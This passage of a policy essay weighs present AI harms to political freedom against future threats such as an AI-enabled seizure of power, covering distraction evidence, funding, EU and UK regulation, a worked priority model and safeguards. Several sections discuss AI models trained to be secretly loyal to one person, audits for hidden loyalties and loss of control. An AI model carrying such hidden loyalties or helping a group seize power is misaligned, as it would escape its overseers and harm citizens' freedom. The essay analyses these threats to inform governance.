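This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants could give both kinds of risk a high rating without choosing between them, while a minister who hires ten people to study one danger can't assign the same ten to another. The experiments also tested the effect of a single reading rather than years of news coverage. The warnings were about humanity's survival, and warnings about a coup might affect readers differently.

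*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That reading is more accurate than the one in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which goes too far in treating the study as proof that the claim of distraction is false. Hoes also draws a modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

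### Whether worry is limited at all

The argument's first step relies on an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry". The pandemic offered a natural test of it, because people suddenly had a frightening new problem to worry about besides climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid.

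Other studies disagree, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed. It cites some evidence that people discussed climate change less online during the pandemic and paid less attention to news about it. Attention can therefore fall even when worry doesn't. People can stay just as worried about police surveillance while reading fewer articles about it, and a campaign that needs readers this month may suffer as a result.

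### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. If warnings of extinction persuade so few people, they are unlikely to draw many supporters away from campaigns about present harms.

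The test measured what people found compelling but not whether they later signed a petition or called a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for campaign and policy organisations, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. They take the risk of extinction seriously but want to use concerns about jobs and children to build demand for regulation that would reduce that risk. If that strategy works, attention to present harms helps people prepare for future ones.

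None of the six themes was surveillance, elections or free speech. Campaigners for political freedom may therefore compete for attention more with other present harms, such as job losses, than with talk of extinction. They also compete with problems other than AI. In a survey of five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

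Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions have more influence over policy than voters do. So for AI, competition among funders and officials probably matters more than competition for the public's concern.

### Money and researchers

A foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, so money seems an obvious case of competition. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for technical research. Whether this cost work on present harms anything depends on what the funder would otherwise have done:

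loss to present harms = money spent on future risks × share that would otherwise have gone to present harms

Work on present harms lost $4 million if a tenth of the $40 million would otherwise have gone to it, and lost nothing if the funder would otherwise have spent all of the money on something unrelated to AI. Warnings about future harms might also interest new donors in AI generally, and their donations could more than make up for a loss.

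The evidence from 2023 shows no large loss of attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after the warnings about extinction, and that organisations working on present harms continued to receive grants. For example, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. One statistical model, however, linked greater interest in existential risk to fewer searches about copyright. Search counts are a crude measure, and foundations can take months to change their priorities.

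Funding for both causes seems to have grown since. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, reports half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics and governance, and Klein (2026), in *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, counts more than $200 million in new safety funding in early 2026. Both articles come from a website that promotes grants, and their categories overlap, since Almeida lists Open Philanthropy's $40 million for technical safety research under ethics. More importantly, growth in both doesn't rule out distraction, because money for present harms might have grown faster without the warnings about future risks.

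Established researchers can't easily switch between the two causes. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), safety papers concentrate on technical subjects such as adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to make it fail, while ethics papers focus on bias and other social effects. A specialist in adversarial attacks who left AI safety would probably not move to research that involves interviewing welfare claimants. Students have more choice, so the two causes are most likely to compete for people at universities. Roytburg and Miller suspect that arguments about distraction help keep the two research communities apart.

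### Legislators and regulators

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that warnings about catastrophe have led legislators to neglect present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check these examples.

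They show that a government can address present harms while people warn about future ones, but not that it gave present harms as much time as it would have otherwise. Competition for attention is easier to see when an agenda has a fixed number of places. At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally favours global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution.

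Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a harder case. The technology secretary at the time told Parliament in a letter that the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which other government programmes would handle (Kyle, 2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

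The government replied in a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament that nothing had been displaced, because the institute's work had never centred on free speech or bias. Fear of distant catastrophe also explains the new remit poorly. The institute's priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and Fortune (2025) reports that Kyle presented the change as a way to help AI grow the economy.

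The clearest example of present harms losing their place is the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. The code lists the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, report that the third draft, in March 2025, made only four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Risks to free expression, privacy and democratic processes were optional, and so was discrimination, which had previously been compulsory.

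The drafters reasoned that the compulsory risks should be those that come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. CDT, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this was too narrow a reading of the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights. A rule that ranks risks by how advanced the AI must be will tend to put surveillance and discrimination last, because older systems can already do both.

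But the drafters could have listed more than four risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame pressure from companies for the short list, and one participant in a workshop on the code said requirements needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. If companies can limit the total number of duties, each duty concerning future AI may displace one concerning present harms. However, removing loss of control from the list would not necessarily restore free expression, because the companies might accept the shorter list.

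### Where the argument holds

| Resource | Is it limited? | Do warnings about the future take it from present harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Public worry | Not strictly | Probably not |
| News coverage | Yes | Possibly, though other news competes with both |
| Research money | Yes, for each funder | No sign of a large loss so far |
| Researchers | Yes | Perhaps among students, less among specialists |
| Legislative time and regulators' duties | Yes | Plausibly within one agency or code, but not clearly across a whole government |

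The evidence is weakest for legislatures and regulators, where competition for attention is also most plausible. Researchers could improve it by using parliamentary records to count the hours committees spent on police surveillance before and after a surge of warnings about advanced AI, and to check whether total time on AI grew. If committees spent less time on surveillance while total time on AI stayed the same, that would support the distraction argument. If both grew, the warnings may have helped. Comparing several countries would make it easier to separate the effect of the warnings from that of an election or a police scandal.

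## Setting priorities when the dates are uncertain

A parliamentary committee with time for only one bill may have to choose between limits on police cameras, which are already in the streets, and rules on who may command an AI-run army, which doesn't exist yet. The choice depends not only on which danger comes first, but also on how severe each one is and whether the work to prevent it can wait. A mild harm this year may deserve less work than a severe one in 2033.

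### What matters besides the date

The size of a loss depends on how many people lose their freedom, how much of it they lose and for how long. Lock-in makes a loss larger because people can't end it at the next election. Lead times also vary. An election office can correct a wrong date on its website in an afternoon, while an army needs years to change its equipment.

The number of people already at work on a problem affects how much a newcomer can add, since the first few usually take the most useful tasks. A common rule of thumb assumes that each doubling of the workforce achieves about the same amount. In that case,

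value of one more person is proportional to size of the problem ÷ number of people already working on it

As a rule of thumb, the good a newcomer can do is proportional to the size of a problem divided by the number of people already working on it. A problem half as large with a tenth as many people would then let a newcomer do five times as much good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that so few people work on AI-driven power concentration that it could be a hundredth as important as human extinction caused by AI and still compete for a newcomer's time. That ratio depends heavily on the rule of thumb, and a field may have few people because nobody knows what to do in it.

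Waiting can also teach us more, but that helps only if the answer arrives while there is still time to act and could change what people do. A political party can run a trial to learn within one campaign whether AI text conversations win votes, but no such trial is possible for a coup.

### Whether a later loss counts for less

A loss in 2036 is less certain than one this year because the technology may stall or somebody else may prevent the harm. This is a good reason to give the later loss less weight. But if a forecaster has already multiplied the loss by a 5% chance that it happens, reducing it again for being speculative would count the same doubt twice.

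Economists also give less weight to future money because they expect people to be richer by then, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. That reason doesn't apply well to political freedom, since a rich person who loses the vote loses as much say as a poor person does.

Most philosophers reject the further claim that a loss counts for less merely because it is later. They think that when a person lives is as arbitrary a reason for neglecting them as their race or gender. Lloyd (2021) disagrees in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. Lloyd imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people Lloyd discussed the case with thought it right to stop the first. Lloyd argues that nearness in time could strengthen a duty to help, much as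 many philosophers think family ties do. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, offers a different defence, in which each generation may favour its closer descendants over more distant ones.

This dispute matters little for threats expected within ten years. Most of the people a coup in 2036 would harm are already alive, so Mogensen's argument barely applies. Lloyd cites a survey in which the median participant thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. That is a discount of about 1.2% a year if the rate is constant. A loss ten years away would count for 89% of the same loss today, and one fifty years away for 56%. The discount could therefore change someone's view of gradual disempowerment, but it is too small to settle whether to prioritise surveillance now or a coup in 2036.

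### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge introduced the dilemma that a technology is hard to predict while it is new and hard to change later. But he thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He wanted institutions that adapt to new evidence. A city might, for instance, approve a camera network for three years, after which the contract ends and the police must delete the footage unless the council votes to renew. Opponents would then not have to win a vote to remove the cameras.

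*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it is real but often escapable. Regulators did well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. For example, they could know that a new engine's exhaust would pollute the air without understanding every detail of the engine. They also did well when engineers could build precautions into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people and politicians responded, or when the technology was diffuse and hard to define.

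Some of AI's threats to political freedom are easier to address now than others. Secret police kept files on dissidents long before face recognition, so legislators already know how surveillance does harm and don't need to wait for more evidence. Military AI is somewhat like aviation in that a few large organisations buy the equipment, and designers could build in a requirement that two people approve certain orders. Chatbots as a source of news and the slow loss of citizens' bargaining power are harder to address, because both depend on how millions of people respond. More research on these two threats would be very valuable, while detailed rules written now would probably miss the problem.

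Even in the successful cases, regulation usually came late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they cleaned them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that such delays are tolerable only if nature can absorb the damage and nothing collapses or changes irreversibly in the meantime. Lock-in is the political equivalent of such a collapse, so responding late to an AI-run army is much riskier than responding late to campaign adverts.

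Lazar's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists four conditions that favour acting before harm appears: the technology is advancing fast, discoveries may reach society quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. Lazar thinks AI meets these conditions, but accepts that the second is contentious. Companies can send a new model to billions of people in a software update, but other uses of AI will take much longer to arrive. Police software will probably come into use sooner than military equipment. Lazar grants that when a threat is too speculative to suggest any specific action, the best strategy is probably to gather better evidence first.

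### Which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares the reasons for working on a risk early and late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form or the best way to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years on a solution may find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have come up with it anyway.

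Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Changing a field's direction does more good before people have gone far the wrong way. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career, and an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research must be done in sequence, so extra staff in the final year can't make up for a late start. Ord thought it plausible that specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

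Those figures were guesses about threats to humanity's survival, and Ord wrote when experts' median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Nearsightedness matters less for a threat that may be four years away. The distinction is still useful for slower threats. A student who worries about gradual disempowerment in the 2050s would probably achieve more by learning how tax systems work than by drafting a tax code for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

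Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking one. His own median for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts by presidential term, which gives a 28% chance that it arrives during the current term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. A plan that works only under the next president would leave out about two-thirds of the possibilities.

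Slow projects can keep most of their value despite this uncertainty. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord sees roughly a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. But fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, which raises the value of direct work today. Ord notes that this effect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

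### Which problems could wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that it makes sense to leave some hard problems to AI if it will soon be better than people at research. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today, for example, will make little difference once AI can search much faster.

They argue that it fails when the danger arrives before the help. A small group might seize a country using AI that is good enough for a coup but not yet good enough to advise everyone else on how to prevent one. More capable AI might come later, but the group would control it.

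Some opportunities to act also close early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. Such precedents can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiations and terms of office take years, and better AI would not necessarily shorten them.

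Their most interesting example concerns agreements that people will make only while they don't know who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power from advanced AI over a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree in advance to share, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to agree. In the United States, almost everyone might now support a rule that no person or tiny group may take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who would gain from breaking that rule, those people will oppose it.

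Political parties can already partly predict who would benefit from military AI. A party in office knows it would benefit from an army whose AI obeys the president, at least until it loses an election. Parties are therefore most likely to agree on rules for such AI where they expect to alternate in power, and agreement becomes harder as one of them pulls ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50%, and think it could well start by the mid-2030s. They add that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary. For instance, a government could agree now on measures that take effect only if AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison works well for contingency plans but less well for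 legislation, because even a law that never takes effect uses committee time that could have gone to another bill.

Hadshar gives two further reasons to start with threats that come early. They will arise in a world more like today's, which people understand better, and less AI labour will be available to help with them than with later threats. But Hadshar thinks a seizure of power might come only after a long and messy period of change. A plan to protect today's US government from a coup could be irrelevant by then, if some new kind of organisation had taken over much of the government's work.

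### A worked example

An invented example shows how a date can affect priorities. Suppose a funder can pay for a year's work on either surveillance or a possible seizure of power. Surveillance reduces a country's political freedom by 1 unit a year for ten years, and the country can later recover half of the loss. A seizure of power has a 5% chance of happening and would reduce political freedom by 200 units, because people could not undo it.

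expected loss from surveillance = 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5 units

expected loss from a seizure of power = 0.05 × 200 = 10 units

A year's work removes 10% of either loss, so it is worth 0.5 units on surveillance and 1.0 on a seizure of power. But the work on a seizure has a lead time of three years and achieves nothing if the seizure comes before then:

value of work on a seizure = 1.0 × (1 − share of the danger that falls within three years)

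The two options are equally good when half the danger falls within three years. If more than half does, the funder should choose surveillance, even though a seizure would be the larger and more urgent threat.

If the danger is much further away, the work on a seizure keeps its full value but no longer has to start now. Suppose the funder will pay for one project this year and the other next year. Delaying the surveillance work by a year reduces its value from 0.5 to 0.45, because one of the ten years will have passed. The table shows the total value of each order.

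| If the seizure would come in | Surveillance work first | Seizure work first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 |
| 3½ years | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45 |
| 10 years | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45 |

The order makes a large difference only in the middle row. The case for working on a future threat first is strongest when the threat is far enough away for the work to take effect in time, but too close to put the work off. Here that means three to four years away. If the alternative were to delay the work by five years, the range would be three to eight years.

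A funder who doesn't know the date can average the rows. If all three are equally likely, starting with surveillance is worth 0.83 units and starting with the seizure is worth 1.12. The funder should then start with the seizure, because a year's delay would reduce the value of the surveillance work only slightly but might make the work on the seizure useless.

Different figures can reverse this result. If the country could recover none of what it lost to surveillance, a year's work on either threat would be worth 1.0, and any near-term danger of a seizure would favour work on surveillance. If a seizure caused a loss of 50 units instead of 200, a year's work on it would be worth only 0.25. A large enough estimate of the loss can make any future catastrophe the priority, so it is worth checking whether the conclusion holds with a much smaller one.

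The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice. A tenth year of work on a problem usually achieves less than the first, and a lawyer who represents protesters can't simply switch to testing AI models. The funder might learn something during the first year that changes the plan for the second. The model also counts freedom that is later recovered as no loss, but a person who spends 2027 in prison never gets that year back, even if the country fully recovers. Finally, it assumes the two threats are independent, although one may make the other more likely.

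### Whether governing later AI depends on political freedom now

In *How AI might impact democracy*, written before the 2023 British summit on AI safety, Read argues that if AI erodes democracy now, people will also lose the power to control long-term risks from advanced AI. Read therefore wanted the summit to add protecting democratic systems to its objectives. If this is right, work on present harms to democracy also helps people control long-term risks, so those who care only about the distant future should support it too.

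The argument is strongest for the danger that a government will itself misuse AI. Limiting a president's use of AI requires a legislature that can pass a law, a court that can enforce it and reporters who can find out when somebody breaks it. A country that loses these in 2028 will have few ways to stop an AI-enabled coup in 2034. The argument is weaker for other dangers, because an autocracy also has reasons to prevent AI from causing accidents or escaping its control, and it may be able to shut down a company faster than a democracy could.

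How much a loss of political freedom weakens the ability to regulate AI depends on which freedom people lose and where. The election adverts of 2026 apparently did little to weaken that ability, while the capture of a supreme court could weaken it severely. Face recognition in Moscow does great harm to Russians but has little effect on who governs the American companies that build the most advanced models. Since most threats to courts and legislatures don't come from AI, this may be a reason to support ordinary defenders of judicial independence more than specialists in AI.

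In the worked example, suppose 1 of the 5 percentage points of coup risk exists only because surveillance makes opposition harder. Ending the surveillance would then prevent a further 2 units of expected loss, and a year's work on it would be worth 0.7 instead of 0.5. To match the 1.0 for work on preventing a seizure of power, surveillance would have to be responsible for half of the coup risk. Read's argument is a good reason to give more weight to some present harms, but it doesn't show that present harms should always come first.

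### What funders, legislators and researchers could do

The best use of someone's time depends on their job as well as on their view of the dates.

| | Damage has already begun | A seizure of power within ten years | Slow loss over decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Lawyers and secure communications for dissidents, and audits of police systems | Tests for hidden loyalties in AI, and draft rules for military AI | Training, long-running data collection and money saved for later |
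| Legislator | Limits on what police may collect, buy and keep | Rules on who commands military AI, and enough staff to run ministries without it | Tax and constitutional protections, some with triggers |
| Researcher | Measure how much AI adds to repression | Study how quickly states come to depend on AI | Find early signs that citizens are losing influence |

Funders can prepare for several possible dates more easily than other groups can, because they can divide their money. Dividing it only in proportion to how likely each view is would be a mistake. A view with a 20% chance of being right may still deserve the next grant if almost nobody else is funding the work it calls for, and a more likely view may already have plenty of support.

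Legislators will find it hard to prioritize preventing a coup in 2034, because the benefit will come after several elections and voters may never know about it. Rules that take effect only when AI reaches a certain point can help, because they place very little burden on today's voters. Legislators who expect a slow loss of political freedom over decades should also start early on anything that needs a constitutional amendment, since citizens have the most bargaining power at the beginning.

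Researchers are constrained mainly by how long their training takes. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, too late for the near term but possibly in time for a threat in the mid-2030s. Someone who expects the danger to begin in 2029 would do better to take a job in government or at an AI company soon. Researchers don't have to be certain of the date to choose, and a group of them can prepare for more possible dates than any one of them can.

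### Measures that could help at every date

People who disagree about dates can still support the same measure if it would help under several of their views. Hadshar favours this kind of work for now because so little research has compared the routes to power concentration.

Limits on surveillance are probably the best example. Requiring police to delete records of people who aren't suspects protects protesters this year, keeps an archive out of the hands of a later government, and leaves citizens freer to organise if they slowly lose economic influence. Deletion protects people better than a rule about how police may use the records, because a new government can change the rule but can't recover deleted files. Legislators could also require a warrant for location data that agencies now buy from brokers. These limits wouldn't stop a coup by an AI-run army, but they would make it harder for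 the plotters to find the people most likely to resist.

Whistleblower protection helps wherever a plan depends on secrecy. Engineers might notice that somebody is training a model to obey the chief executive, and officials might see a police database turn into a list of critics. Both need to be able to report it without losing their jobs. But this protection helps only while people, rather than AI, do these jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI researchers will lose most of their influence over AI companies once AI has automated their research. Whistleblowers will lose their influence in the same way, so the protection will be most useful in the next few years, even if the danger itself comes later.

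Disclosure laws give outsiders some of the same information without requiring anyone to risk a career. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

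Neither law was mainly a response to threats to political freedom. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk largely in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to one person might struggle to show that this met the definition. Legislators could close the gap fairly easily by adding hidden loyalties and large-scale political surveillance to the dangers that companies must assess and staff may report. The laws also apply to developers, not to the governments that use their models, so they do little about a president who openly demands an obedient system.

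Courts and parliaments could also use capable AI to keep pace with the executive. Hadshar wants both branches and investigative journalists to have access to the best systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing the purchasing rules and training staff takes time, so this work has to start before the need is urgent.

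A parliament that gets its AI from a ministry, or from a company it is supposed to regulate, could become less independent. To avoid this, it would need at least two suppliers, and staff who can check the AI's answers. Used badly, the AI could also speed up gradual disempowerment. A judge can use AI to search ten thousand documents and still decide the case, but signing whatever the AI drafts hands over some of the court's power. That risk is a reason to limit how courts and parliaments use AI, but probably not to leave the executive as the only branch with good AI.

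Hadshar also supports "law-following AI", which means training the government's AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection that officials now provide by refusing such orders themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a system that must obey both the constitution and the president needs guidance on how certain it must be that the two conflict before it refuses. Law-following AI would also be little help against a ruler who changes the law first, as leaders in an executive coup often do.

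### When one protection weakens another

Protection against one group can give more power to another. Hadshar gives the example of auditing AI models for secret loyalties. An audit could stop a company from taking over the government, but it would also remove a hidden switch that a well-meaning company might have used to disable its models if the government abused them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar trade-off in merging all advanced AI development into one project. Developers would feel less pressure to neglect safety to win a race, but whoever ran the project would have enormous power.

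American controls on new models are the clearest current case. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump signed an order in early June 2026 asking AI companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

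Within two weeks the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) described swift opposition to the change of policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in its *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", and worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors".

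In October the government still had not published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Reviewing models before release is useful because government experts could check whether a model is dangerously good at breaking into computer networks or has hidden loyalties. The 30 days of early access are not a large advantage in themselves. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a model 30 days ahead handles tasks only about a fifth longer. The greater danger is that officials can delay or withdraw a model for reasons they don't have to publish. Companies that depend on officials' goodwill may hesitate to refuse other requests, such as help with surveillance.

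Whether such a system reduces the overall risk depends on who is more likely to seize power. Suppose the 5% chance of a seizure in the worked example consists of 2% from company leaders and 3% from heads of government. If release controls cut the risk from company leaders to 1% but raise the risk from heads of government to 4.5%, the total rises to 5.5%. In the estimates that nonplus published, most of the risk comes from heads of government, which is a reason to examine closely any measure that gives them more control.

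Legislators could keep much of the benefit at a lower risk. A law could list the dangers that justify delaying a model's release, let companies challenge a delay order in court within days, and give the legislature's experts the same early access as the president's. It could also expire after two years unless renewed, since by then the models will have changed and the officials who decide which ones the public can use may have changed too.
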